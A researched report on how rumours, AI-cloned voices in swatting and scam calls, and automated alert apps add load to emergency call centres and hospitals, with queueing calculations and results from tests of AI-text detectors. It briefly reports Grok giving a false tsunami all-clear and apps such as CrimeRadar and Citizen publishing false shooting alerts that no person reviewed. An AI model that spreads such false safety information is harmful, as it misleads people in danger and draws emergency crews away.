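Measuring calls caused by rumours would not be difficult in principle. Call-takers could ask how the caller learned of the emergency and record whether it was first-hand, from someone they knew or from a post. Honolulu's police identified about 2,000 calls about the missile alert, although they were looking for a single cause with a known starting time. A busy centre may not have the few seconds the question takes, so it could ask only a sample of callers or ring some back the next day. It would then need to match those calls to a particular post and find out how many local people saw it, a figure only the platform has.

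### Rumours that keep people away

A follow-through rate includes only people who call or turn up because of a rumour. Rumours can also make people stay away, as false stories about health workers did during the West African Ebola epidemic. Suppose a hospital normally sees 200 patients a day. A rumour that patients are catching a deadly infection there keeps 20 patients at home, and another rumour, about poisoned water, brings in 20 healthy people. The hospital still records 200 patients, but staff are spending time on 20 healthy people while 20 who need care have stayed at home.

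Avoidance is harder to measure than a surge in calls because people who stay away leave no record of their reasons. It can also spread far beyond the people at risk. After the Goiânia accident, sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cloth, fell by a quarter, although the main contaminated sites covered only about one square kilometre.

An AI-generated false all-clear could have a similar effect in a flood or tsunami. Fewer people would call at first, and some would go home or stay there, so the demand for rescue would come later and be more serious. Grok gave a false all-clear during the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, but no one has published an estimate of how many people changed their plans because of it.

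Alarmed callers can keep other people from getting help. Some of the roughly 2,500 Honolulu callers who could not get through may have had ordinary emergencies. The police chief said operators would phone all of them back to check, which added about 2,500 calls to the work of an already overloaded centre.

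## False emergency calls made with synthetic voices

A hoax call can reach emergency services without first alarming the public, because the false report goes straight to a call-taker. The best-known example is swatting, in which a caller invents a shooting, a bomb or a hostage-taking to bring armed police to an address. The name comes from SWAT, the heavily armed units of American police forces. Swatting began as a prank among video-game players. CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024), a poster from the American cybersecurity agency for 911 centres, now lists motives including harassment, intimidation and drawing police away before a larger event.

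### How many centres receive hoax calls

The broadest figures come from a survey by APCO International, an association of people who work in emergency call centres, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a group that Motorola Solutions set up to share information about threats to emergency services. It ran from 4 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 and drew 766 responses. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives the number of swatting incidents that respondents had handled in the past year:

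| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 8% |
| 1 to 5 | 473 | 62% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 13% |
| More than 10 | 68 | 9% |
| Could not say | 60 | 8% |

Of the respondents, 641 (84%) had dealt with at least one incident. But nearly nine in ten of these had dealt with ten or fewer, which is less than one a month.

The 84% figure probably overstates how many American centres receive such calls, because people who have handled a hoax have more reason to answer a survey about hoaxes. The report also treats each response as a separate centre, but APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as 766 professionals, so two colleagues could have reported the same incident. On the other hand, centres probably miss some of these calls, since they often log them under general headings such as "false alarm". The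 report describes a surge in swatting but notes that the survey did not measure change over time. Motorola, which sells call-handling systems, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

The evidence on AI is much weaker. The report counts 262 "instances" of call-takers hearing AI-generated voices, but does not explain whether an instance is a call or a respondent. If it is a respondent, about a third of those surveyed had heard such a voice. If it is a call, AI was involved in at most about 14% of hoaxes, because the table implies at least 1,821 incidents. Call-takers identified these voices by ear, so they may have counted people who sounded robotic and would have missed synthetic voices that sounded natural.

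The FBI's August 2026 update to its public warning about swatting does not mention AI. It reports that the targets have shifted from private individuals towards schools, government buildings, hospitals and other public places, and describes recent incidents as part of a larger coordinated effort against many places at once. Hospital staff can lose time to these calls even when the caller does not dial 911. According to KBZK's *'Swatting' hoax targets Fergus and Gallatin counties* (2026), a man phoned a medical centre in Lewistown, Montana, in March 2026 and claimed to be holding his family hostage. Staff kept him on the line with a nurse while they alerted the police.

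Hoaxers were using synthetic voices in emergency calls by early 2023. That February, a caller told police he had put explosives in a high school in Dubuque, Iowa. The school locked down, and police searched it and found nothing. The Dubuque police told Vice (2023) that the 911 calls in the case used "an automated or synthesized voice". Vice traced them to a person who made hoax calls for money and had published 35 recordings, all but two of which seemed to use a synthetic voice. Vice could not tell whether an AI model or an older speech program had produced the voice. It could answer a call-taker's questions almost immediately, so the hoaxer was not simply playing a recording.

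More recent claims about AI tend to have less evidence behind them. In December 2025, a caller reported armed students at the high school in Hudson, Massachusetts, and the school district told families that the caller had used AI, according to Boston 25 News. Police swept the building twice with help from state police dogs, as they would have had to do if the caller had used his own voice.

### A choice between two errors

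A call-taker who doubts a caller can make two mistakes: send a crew to nothing, or ignore a real emergency. The second is usually far worse, and a simple rule shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the report is true, M the harm of ignoring a real emergency, and F the harm of a wasted trip. Sending a crew is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (M + F)

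Suppose that ignoring a real emergency is 200 times as bad as a wasted trip. A crew should then go whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Reddish's fire department has answered nine false reports of house fires in a row, but there is still perhaps a one in ten chance that the tenth is real. That is about twenty times the threshold, so the department should send a full crew.

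Police have what the Public Safety Threat Alliance calls a "no-fail" duty to treat every report as true until somebody proves otherwise, and they tend to respond even when they suspect a hoax. In January 2025 a man told police in Berkeley, California, that he had shot his girlfriend. They suspected a hoax at once but still sent officers, who found nothing amiss, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Police field 'swatting' call in South Berkeley* (2025). In Hopkinton, Massachusetts, the police chief recalled that a report of a school shooting looked like swatting "right from the start". An officer already on the grounds was at the door in 44 seconds, according to Hopkinton Independent's *Select Board reviews emergency preparedness tactics*.

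A service can also send a crew and warn it that the call may be fake. This is often the safest course, according to an article in Contact Center Pipeline (2026) by Jeremy DeMar, who works for Intrado, a company that supplies 911 systems. The warning matters most in swatting, because officers who expect a gunman may point weapons at a family that has no idea why they are there. In at least one case, according to Vice, police have killed the person at the address. A warning makes such a visit safer but saves little crew time.

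On 1 April 2026, somebody telephoned a threat to a high school in Williamstown, Massachusetts. Officers from four police forces searched the school and its surroundings, with help from the fire and ambulance services, and classes resumed 46 minutes after the school alerted the police, according to the Town of Williamstown's *“Swatting” Incident at Mount Greylock Regional High School* (2026). The town does not give the number of officers. If there were 15, a call that probably lasted a few minutes used more than 11 hours of police time in the search alone.

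A single hoax call can also cause as much public alarm as a rumour read by thousands, and lead worried people to make genuine calls. During a hoax at a school of about 1,200 students in Twin Falls, Idaho, students hid in classrooms and texted their parents for an hour while police swept both floors three times, according to Michigan Public (2023). Worried parents then came to the school. The Public Safety Threat Alliance warns that parents can also fill the phone lines, while requests for help from neighbouring forces tie up the radio channels.

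### Honest callers who have heard a cloned voice

Some people make false emergency calls because a synthetic voice has deceived them. A woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called 911 in late 2025 after someone using her mother's phone number said her mother was being held at gunpoint. She had heard what sounded like her mother's voice in the background. Officers tracked the mother's phone, made a high-risk stop of the car it was in, and found that the mother was safe and the driver had done nothing wrong, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police*. In July 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, received a similar call that imitated a daughter's voice. Police found the daughter unharmed in another city, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scammers Allegedly Used AI-Generated Voice in Boone County, Missouri, Kidnapping Ransom Scam*.

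The use of AI in such cases is an inference. A Kansas City police spokesman told Axios that victims rarely know whether the voice belonged to a real person. Whether or not the voice was synthetic, the call-taker hears a frightened relative who believes what she is reporting, and software that analysed her voice would correctly identify it as human.

These scams are the closest known match for a false plea that seems to come from a relative. The scammer usually demands money, and so would prefer that nobody called 911. During a flood or an earthquake, a family might be unable to reach the relative to check, and emergency services would have many more genuine reports of missing people to compare the plea with.

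### Alerts that no person checked

False reports can also come from automated systems without anyone meaning to deceive. Several apps use AI to transcribe emergency radio and send summaries to people nearby. In April 2026 one of them, CrimeRadar, falsely reported a shooting at an elementary school in Mount Vernon, Missouri. The company apologised and said its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at", according to Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids*. In Oregon the same app turned "Shop with a Cop", a Christmas charity event, into a report that somebody had shot an officer, as Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*.

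Speed contributes to false alerts. The crime-alert app Citizen published AI-written alerts before any employee had read them, leaving staff to correct them afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*. One alert changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident".

An app can also transcribe the words correctly and still produce a false report. On 30 January 2026 CrimeRadar reported a fire in the centre of Frederick, Colorado, after picking up a training exercise, according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. The fire district plans to hold future exercises on a channel the public can't hear. In Columbia, Missouri, a false alert about a teenager's shooting cited radio traffic from three counties, none of which covers the city, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false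 report of downtown shooting* (2025).

Nobody knows how often the apps are wrong. Firehouse notes that CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports around Longmont, Colorado, in one day, and that some described real incidents accurately. The police and fire officials who complain about the apps mostly see the failures. There is also little evidence about extra work for call centres. When the neighbourhood network Nextdoor wrongly reported a gunman at a federal building in Boulder, dispatchers received "several" calls, and the police had to check whether anything had happened. The AI tool that produced the alert had picked up an old online post.

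In a disaster, these apps could make a hoax harder to contain. Radio traffic includes many reports that crews have not yet arrived to confirm. If a dispatcher sends a boat to a family that does not exist, an app could publish the dispatch as news before the boat arrives. If residents then called about it, their calls would seem to confirm the original report. No one appears to have documented this happening. Nextdoor has since added checks on alerts about wildfires and mass shootings, and lets local agencies flag mistakes.

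### How far this carries over to disasters

Nearly all the known cases are single hoaxes against a school, a home or a public building on an otherwise normal day. No published report appears to describe synthetic voices flooding a call centre during a storm, fire or earthquake. The closest cases are campaigns that spread many calls over many places. Before AI voices were common, NPR (2022) traced one phone number that had called 125 places in 19 states. Fox News describes 36 false reports that affected nearly 230 schools in New York State in one day. These calls were a serious problem for each police force involved, but such a campaign gives any one call centre only a few extra calls.

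It also seems that few people make such calls. The Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* describes more than 375 hoax and threat calls by Alan Filion between August 2022 and January 2024. That is about five a week nationwide, and his arrest ended them. This fits the attention view, under which few people will make hoax calls however easy it becomes. The best argument for the scale view is that a single caller could do much more with AI, because voice systems can now hold a conversation without a person directing them. The survey contains no sign of this yet, though it closed in January 2026.

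Motives may also limit false calls during disasters. Swatting attracts people because one call brings armed police, frightens the victims and often gets news coverage, whereas a false flood rescue call brings only a small boat crew. But the man who posted about a dozen false pleas for help after the Noto earthquake wanted only a response, and someone like him might be satisfied with a boat crew.

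The biggest change in a disaster is how much harm each mistake can do. On a quiet day, a wasted trip uses some fuel and an hour of a crew's time. When every crew is busy, it may leave someone else in danger. If the crew would otherwise have gone to an equally serious and certainly genuine emergency, F is as large as M, and the threshold for sending a crew rises from 0.5% to 50%. Dispatchers can no longer send someone to every doubtful call and have to rank them.

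Ranking calls is dangerous for honest callers whose reports sound doubtful. Some clues that expose a swatting call are also much less useful in a flood. One sign in Hopkinton was that nobody else had reported gunfire, since a real school shooting brings many calls. But a family trapped upstairs by a flood may be the only people who know they are there. A synthetic voice doesn't prove that a call is a hoax either, because someone who can't speak, or doesn't speak the local language, may use a device to talk to the call-taker. After Noto, more than half of the rescue requests that other posts contradicted may have been genuine.

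Unlike the people who read those posts, a call-taker can ask questions, but during a surge every extra question lengthens the queue. Call centres would also struggle to notice if hoaxes had already increased during a disaster. In the survey, 277 respondents reported that no outside body tracks their swatting incidents. When calls are stacking up, staff also take the next one before they write up the last.

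## How much extra demand overloads a call centre or a hospital

The effect of extra calls on waiting times depends on how many call-takers are on duty, how busy they already are and how long each call lasts. Thirty extra calls might cause no noticeable delay at one call centre but leave callers at another waiting for minutes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate the expected wait from these three numbers. Los Angeles police use a calculator of this kind to work out how many 911 call-takers they need, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026).

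### Offered load and Erlang C

Offered load measures how much work the callers bring:

a = λ × h

Here λ is the number of calls per hour and h is the average handling time in hours. The load a is measured in erlangs, and one erlang keeps one call-taker busy all the time. Sixty calls an hour at three minutes each make 60 × 0.05 = 3 erlangs. Three call-takers could handle that load only if each call began just as another ended. Real calls bunch together, so a centre needs more call-takers than its load in erlangs.

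The Erlang C formula gives P, the chance that a caller has to wait, when N call-takers share a single queue:

X = (a^N / N!) × N / (N − a)

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X)

N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, and X stands for a term that appears twice. The mean wait is P × h / (N − a). The share of calls that staff answer within a time t is 1 − P × e^(−(N − a)t/h), where e is about 2.718 and t and h are in the same unit. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently, that their lengths vary at random and that nobody hangs up.

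For a small centre with five call-takers and a load of 3 erlangs, X is 243/120 × 5/2, or 5.06. The other terms add up to 16.38, so P is 5.06/21.44, or 23.6%. The mean wait is 0.236 × 180 / 2, about 21 seconds. The table shows results for the same five call-takers under other loads.

| Calls per hour | Minutes per call | Load (erlangs) | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
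|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3.0 | 24% | 21 seconds | 80% |
| 65 | 3 | 3.25 | 30% | 31 seconds | 74% |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | 76% | 4.6 minutes | 27% |
| 95 | 3 | 4.75 | 88% | 10.5 minutes | 14% |
| 100 | 3 | 5.0 | – | Queue grows without limit | – |
| 60 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 76% | 6.9 minutes | 26% |

Five extra calls add 10 seconds to the mean wait when the centre starts at 60 calls an hour, and about six minutes when it starts at 90. The wait depends on the spare capacity, N − a, which falls from 2 erlangs to 0.5 between the first row and the third.

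The last row matters most for generated content. The number of calls is unchanged, but staff have become more suspicious and spend another minute and a half checking each caller's story. That adds as much load as 30 extra calls, and it lengthens the wait even more than those calls would, because each person ahead in the queue takes 50% longer. A few convincing synthetic voices could therefore slow a centre down if they changed how call-takers treat everybody else.

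The table's figures are averages for a call rate that continues indefinitely. At 90 calls an hour the queue takes several hours to reach its long-run length, so a single busy hour would do less harm than the table suggests. Five people who need three minutes per call can finish at most 100 calls an hour. If 120 calls arrive in one hour, about 20 callers are still waiting when it ends, and the last of them waits about 12 minutes. When the rate drops back to 60, staff need another half an hour to clear the backlog.

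### Thirty calls from one false plea

The false plea that drew more than 300,000 views after the Kumamoto earthquake shows how to use the table. If one view in 10,000 led to a phone call, there would be 30 extra calls. If all 30 reached the five-person centre in the same hour, its load would rise from 60 calls to 90 and its mean wait from 21 seconds to 4.6 minutes.

This almost certainly overstates the local effect. Most viewers of a popular post are far away, and emergency networks route calls by the caller's location, so worried viewers in other regions reach call-takers there. Those call-takers then have to pass the reports on, which takes time at both centres, but one centre does not receive all 30 calls. If only a tenth came from local people, the local centre would get three. The calls also arrive over hours, as the post spreads. Even if all 30 reached the local centre, spreading them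 over six hours would mean 65 calls an hour and a mean wait of 31 seconds.

False pleas for help spread during disasters, when call centres are already taking more than their ordinary 60 calls an hour. Two dispatchers were on duty in Kerr County, Texas, when the Guadalupe River flooded before dawn on 4 July 2025. They took 106 calls between 4 and 5 a.m., and the county received 435 in six hours, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of 911 calls during July 4 floods show panic* (2025). The recordings total 23 hours, or about three minutes a call. At that length, the two dispatchers faced 5.6 erlangs in the busiest hour, enough calls to keep between five and six people continuously on the phone.

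The figure of three minutes a call may be too high. Two people cannot talk for 23 hours in six hours, so the recordings probably include time on hold or calls that other staff answered. But even at one minute a call, 106 calls would have kept both dispatchers talking for 88% of the hour. Every reported call that night was about a real flood. A rumour that prompted thirty more one-minute calls would have pushed the load past 2 erlangs, the most that two dispatchers can carry.

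Call counts can also understate demand because they leave out people who could not get through. Police in Japan received 318 emergency calls by shortly after 6 p.m. on the day of the Kumamoto earthquake, which struck at 4:27, according to *熊本強震已有318件緊急通報 熊本縣內至少7起火災* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Eighteen minutes after the earthquake, the telephone company NTT West warned that emergency calls might fail, including where the lines of the agencies that receive them were damaged.

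### How much room centres have

Large centres cope better with a given number of extra calls, because a bigger team can better absorb calls that arrive in bunches. Thirty extra calls an hour would add 9% to the 332 that Los Angeles uses for planning. But many large centres already have no spare capacity. More than one in five dispatch centres in America's 100 biggest cities answer too slowly, according to KFIZ's *New investigation unpacks challenges 911 dispatchers face in Wisconsin and nationwide*.

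Figures from Los Angeles show how sensitive 911 answering times are to staffing and call volume. The police calculated that they need 100 operators on 911 over a 24-hour period to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds. On 4 August 2024 they had 24, not counting non-emergency staff who helped out, and answered 45% of calls in time. A year later they had 34 operators and 2% fewer calls, and the share rose to 65%. Between 14 August 2024 and the same date in 2025, the number of operators rose only from 27 to 28 while calls rose by 6%, and the share fell from 47% to 44%. A rumour that spreads widely in one area could cause a 6% increase in calls.

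The usual performance target would not reveal a single overloaded hour. Under the American standard, centres should assess their performance over at least a full month of calls, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. In one month of data, Seattle's police call centre took 41,217 calls, including 137 in its busiest hour. If staff had answered every call in that hour late, the monthly score would have dropped by about 0.3 percentage points. Measuring whether rumours delay callers therefore requires hourly figures.

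### Hang-ups and repeat calls

Erlang C leaves out hanging up, the most common reaction to a long wait. Martinez Jordan and Stiber (2024), in *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, used the Seattle data to build a simulation that includes it. The centre averaged 57 calls an hour at 204 seconds each, a load of 3.2 erlangs, and 9.42% of callers hung up before anyone answered. The researchers used Erlang C to estimate that the centre needed six call-takers. The load in the busiest hour would have been 7.8 erlangs.

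In the simulation, calls came in clusters, as they do when many people see the same crash, and callers were willing to wait about 49 seconds on average. At 84 calls an hour, the mean wait was only 9.4 seconds, but 27.3% of callers hung up, three times the normal share. Erlang C with six call-takers gives a mean wait of about 84 seconds at that rate. The simulated wait is much shorter largely because people left the queue when it was longest, which shortened it for everyone else. A manager who watched only the average wait would therefore think the centre was coping.

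Nobody knows whether the people who give up waiting are the ones who least need help. Someone who only wants to check a rumour may give up quickly, but so may someone whose phone battery is about to run out.

Redialling makes a surge look larger in call records than the number of people calling, as it probably did in Honolulu. Martinez Jordan and Stiber cite an estimate from NENA that 85% of callers who get a busy signal redial at once. If half of all attempts fail and callers redial after 85% of those failures, 100 people make about 174 calls. At a failure rate of 27%, they make about 130. Duncan (2026), in *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency*, describes a woman in Oakland, California, who was bleeding heavily some weeks after giving birth in 2023. She and her husband both dialled and redialled but nobody picked up, so a log would show several calls for one emergency.

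People who do get through may also ring again. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (2013) treats these callers separately, as "reconnects", since they add load even when staff answer promptly. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that families in Kerr County rang from the second floor, then the attic, then the roof, sometimes within 40 minutes, and that relatives elsewhere phoned on behalf of people trapped by the water. Some repeat calls save work. KSAT reports that people rang to say they were safe, so that crews would stop looking for them. Nobody is likely to cancel a false plea this way, because its author has no reason to call and the strangers who repeated it don't know that they should.

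### The same arithmetic in an emergency department

The same calculation applies to hospitals, although patients stay for hours and calls last minutes. The average number of occupied beds is the number of arrivals per hour multiplied by the average stay in hours. If 10 patients arrive each hour at a department with 50 beds and stay for four hours, they fill 40 beds on average. Suppose a rumour of a chemical leak brings in another 10 people an hour. If staff examine and discharge each of them in an hour, the new arrivals fill the other 10 beds. If doctors observe each of them for four hours in case symptoms appear, the department needs 80 beds.

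A shortage of ward beds can fill an emergency department without any rumour. Admitted patients often wait there until a ward has room, which hospitals call boarding. If two of the ten hourly arrivals need a ward bed and each waits five extra hours for it, boarding fills 10 emergency department beds. A hospital that boards patients on a normal day has therefore already used the space it would need for a sudden influx. Freeing ward beds is often better preparation than adding a tent outside.

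Triage, the short first assessment in which a nurse decides who needs care soonest, can also become the bottleneck. With two nurses and five minutes per patient, Erlang C gives a mean wait of about one minute at 10 arrivals an hour and about 11 minutes at 20. A rumour delays seriously ill patients mainly at this stage, because they wait in the same line as everyone else until a nurse has seen them. After triage, staff can treat them first, so low-risk patients mostly delay one another. A call centre cannot put urgent cases first in this way, because a call-taker cannot tell which waiting call is urgent before answering it.

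Published models of hospital surges barely cover people who come because of a rumour. *Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (2024) draws on earlier work about rationing scarce resources, moving patients between hospitals and predicting bed numbers, much of it on COVID-19. Patients in the pandemic were ill, and each wave lasted for weeks, which left time to open beds and arrange transfers. A crowd of frightened people may arrive and leave within a day. The bed calculations still apply to such a crowd, but a plan that takes three days to carry out would be too slow.

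Real disasters also send people to hospital for reasons unrelated to fear or rumour. Jiji Press' *309 Rushed to Hospitals for Heatstroke in Quake-Hit Kumamoto* (2026) reports that ambulances in Kumamoto Prefecture took 309 people to hospital with heatstroke in the week of the July 2026 earthquake, 89 more than the week before, while the national figure halved. Temperatures there reached 35°C or more in many places, and some people were sleeping in cars or shelters. The increase was about 13 patients a day across the prefecture, which is manageable, but 19 of the 309 were expected to need at least three weeks in hospital. Each of them would occupy a bed for about as long as 500 worried people seen for an hour each.

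### Models that link rumours to demand

Several research groups have combined a model of how a false message spreads with a model of a service that people then overuse. These studies cover power grids and roads. Their methods would transfer fairly easily to call centres and hospitals, but would have the same main weakness there.

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) simulated what would happen to Greater London's electricity network if a false message led many households to use power at the same busy time. To estimate how many people would act on such a message, the researchers showed one to 5,124 people in an online survey and asked how likely they were to follow it, from 0 to 10. Nobody knows how these answers translate into behaviour, so the researchers tried three conversions, in which a 5 meant a 50%, 25% or 12.5%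 chance of acting. The simulated share of the population that followed through ranged from 3.2% to 26.8%, depending on the conversion, how many people first got the message and how they passed it on.

When 30% of people got the message at first, the simulated blackout covered anything from 5.6% of residents to all of them, depending on how many people followed through, which ranged from 9.4% to 26.8%. Spare capacity mattered as much. In one scenario, 35.4% of consumers lost power when lines could carry 10% more than their usual peak, compared with 5.9% at 15% more and 1.4% at 20% more. The grid became unstable close to its limit, as a call centre does.

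Roads behave in a similar way. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2020) simulated a day of traffic in Chicago in which drivers avoided certain streets because of a false report. When the share of drivers who followed the report tripled from 25% to 75%, the number of journeys delayed by an hour or more rose about 27-fold, from about 1,100 to about 29,300. When the false reports concerned streets picked at random and half of drivers believed them, about as many journeys got faster as got slower. This suggests that most untargeted rumours about roads would do little, although the simulation did not include ambulances. In the study's survey, 89% of 3,301 people rated their likelihood of obeying such an alert at 6 or more out of 10. Actual compliance may be lower, because obeying a real alert means changing route.

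Another approach builds the follow-through rate into the model's definitions. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* (Jamalzadeh, Barker and colleagues, 2022) applies an epidemic model, from the same family as the one that fits the toxic-rain rumour in Japan, to electricity demand in Los Angeles County. Its "infected" group consists of people who have heard the false claim and changed their consumption because of it. The model leaves out people who believe the claim but do nothing. In a talk, Barker (2025) described the link between the spread of a claim and the physical network as a "simple threshold", a number of people near a site who receive the claim or act on it. A model like this can show where a shortage would appear first and whether accurate information could prevent it. It cannot show how likely the shortage is, because it starts from a follow-through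 rate that nobody has measured.

The effect on emergency calls can be calculated the same way, with the same weakness. If V local people see a rumour, a fraction f of them phone, and the calls spread evenly over T hours, the extra load is V × f × h / T. The table uses 30,000 local viewers, three-minute calls, a six-hour period and the five-person centre at its normal 60 calls an hour.

| Follow-through rate | Calls | Extra load (erlangs) | Mean wait |
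|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (hypothetical) | 3 | 0.025 | 22 seconds |
| 1 in 250 (Hawaii's largest island, 2018) | 120 | 1 | 1.7 minutes |
| 3.2% (lowest result for London) | 960 | 8 | Queue grows without limit |

The same rumour, reaching the same audience, can be harmless, troublesome or disastrous depending on f. The London rate is almost certainly much too high for emergency calls, because people are far more willing to change when they run a washing machine than to call 911. Even Hawaii's official missile warning produced a rate only about an eighth as high. The first two rows of the table give a more realistic range, and a rumour at the top of that range would hurt a call centre that was already busy. Such models would be much more useful if f came from call logs instead of surveys.

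### What services can do about it

Adding staff has the most predictable effect. At 90 calls an hour, a sixth call-taker would cut the mean wait at the small centre from 4.6 minutes to about 51 seconds, and an eighth would let it answer more than 90% of calls within 15 seconds. But centres lack trained people. Los Angeles had 92 vacancies in October 2025, and new recruits take about a year to train, so a service cannot meet a sudden surge by hiring.

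**Overflow to other centres** uses staff who are already trained. If two five-person centres each took 60 calls an hour, callers would wait an average of 21 seconds with separate queues and under 5 seconds with a shared one. If calls to one centre rose to 90 an hour, the average wait in the shared queue would be about 22 seconds. If both rose to 90, it would be about two minutes, less than half the wait with separate queues. Sharing helps most when a rumour is about one town, and least when a disaster covers a whole region.

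Sending overflow calls to a neighbouring centre doesn't always relieve the overloaded one. During the Kerr County flood, some calls went to neighbouring centres under rules for high volume, according to ABC13's *Texas flooding 911 calls from hard-hit Kerr County released*. Recordings that KSAT (2025) obtained from Kendall County, one of these neighbours, show that staff there answered at least five calls and then transferred them to Kerr, including one about a man on top of a tree in the river. The callers reached a person sooner, but the transfers sent them back to the overloaded dispatchers. Neighbouring centres need a way to enter reports directly into the other county's dispatch system, which would also let staff see when several reports concern the same house.

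Kerr's dispatchers also shortened their calls. According to the city's police chief, they took the critical information and then had to disconnect and move on. Shortening calls reduces waits as effectively as adding staff. If calls at the small centre shrank from three minutes to two, the mean wait at 90 calls an hour would fall from 4.6 minutes to about 14 seconds. But some callers lose a calming voice or advice on how to survive until help comes, and some of them will ring back. Short calls also leave dispatchers less time to notice that a report is false, so an overloaded centre probably has to accept more wasted trips to answer more callers.

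Recorded messages suit callers who only want to know whether something is true. If a recording at the start of the call satisfied half of the 30 rumour callers and they hung up, the small centre would handle 75 calls an hour instead of 90, and the mean wait would be a little over a minute. But a ten-second recording also delays every caller with a real emergency by ten seconds, which is most of the 15 seconds the American standard allows. A recording is worth playing only when the queue is already long and many callers are asking the same question. No published evaluation appears to measure how many emergency callers hang up because a recording answered them.

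**Separate information lines** keep such questions away from emergency numbers, if people use them and someone answers. Los Angeles police promote a non-emergency number, but its staff must take any waiting 911 call first, so the line slows down during a surge. The police rejected a dedicated non-emergency team because it would take operators away from 911. The city's 311 line for municipal services has its own call centre, but it closes at 7 p.m. on weekdays and 5 p.m. at weekends, so it could not take calls about a rumour that spreads at night. Officials in Charleston County, South Carolina, say too few people know when to dial 911 (Baldwin, 2026, *Thousands of 9-1-1 callers hang up before dispatchers can help*), which suggests that a line people first hear of during a disaster will not draw many calls away.

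AI could staff such a line around the clock. NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centres already use it for non-emergency calls. NTIA credits these tools with large reductions at two American centres, but Los Angeles police wrote in October 2025 that they knew of no technology for non-emergency calls that had worked elsewhere. They plan to use AI for transcription and translation and have staff handle the conversation. In a disaster, an automated assistant could also confirm the rumour that prompted the call, as Grok has done.

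**Callbacks** move work from the busiest hour to a quieter one. On NTT West's line for reporting telephone faults, callers leave a recorded message and the company rings back. That doesn't work for a person trapped on a roof, whose phone may be dead an hour later. In Kerr County, a woman who was relaying a 911 operator's instructions to an elderly friend, trapped with water up to his head, found that his phone had cut out. Callbacks work better for people who hung up before anyone answered. Many of them will have redialled and got through by then, so a centre can avoid much of the work by checking their numbers against answered calls before it starts ringing back.

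**Screening sites away from hospitals** can divert patients in the way that an information line diverts callers. The stadium in Goiânia is the clearest success, since almost nobody checked there had to go to hospital. Such a site needs a quick, conclusive test, such as a radiation detector, and people who know how to use it. For a rumour about poisoned water or a gas with delayed symptoms, there may be no such test, and a doctor would have to examine or observe each person. The site would then take doctors and nurses from the hospitals it was meant to relieve. It would still keep the crowd out of the ambulance entrance, and a hospital could run it with fewer staff if poison centres and advice lines had already reassured people without symptoms.

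## Whether detectors can filter out generated reports

Services could avoid much extra work if software removed false reports before anyone had to handle them. Detectors exist for generated text, pictures, video and speech, but they estimate whether an AI model made something, not whether it is true. If a survivor uses a chatbot to translate a plea for help, the report is generated, but a crew should still act on it. The man who invented a trapped family in Wajima after the Noto earthquake wrote his posts without AI, so even a perfect detector would have let them through. Filtering helps only if AI writes most of the false reports and few of the genuine ones, and if the detector works on posts of one or two sentences.

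### Short posts written by AI

*CrisisFake* is the most direct test of detectors on disaster posts. Its researchers started with 3,000 real posts from nine disasters between 2012 and 2017, including Hurricane Harvey, and made three more versions of each, for 12,000 texts. For the first version, a language model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. For the second, a model wrote a new post from a list of the original's facts, such as the place and number of deaths, without seeing the original wording. For the third, a model added a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope to the second version. The researchers counted the original and corrected posts as human and the other two versions as AI.

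Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are, because AI models tend to choose words to which other models also assign a high probability. The researchers tested two detectors of this kind, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, each using models from five families to calculate predictability. They also asked models from four of the families directly whether a person or an AI had written each post, which made fourteen set-ups in total.

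The fourteen detector set-ups had AUROC scores between 0.402 and 0.517. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human post, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Twelve set-ups fell below 0.5, which means they tended to give the human posts higher "AI" scores than the AI posts.

To use a detector, a service has to choose a score above which it treats a post as AI-written. The researchers set these cut-offs on 6,000 other texts from 42 different disasters, aiming to flag at most 5% of human posts. The best of the fourteen set-ups then caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones. Looser cut-offs did not help. One set-up caught 99.7% of the AI posts but also flagged 99.8% of the human ones. OSM-Det, a detector that other researchers had trained on social media posts, had an AUROC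 of 0.521, caught 10.4% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones.

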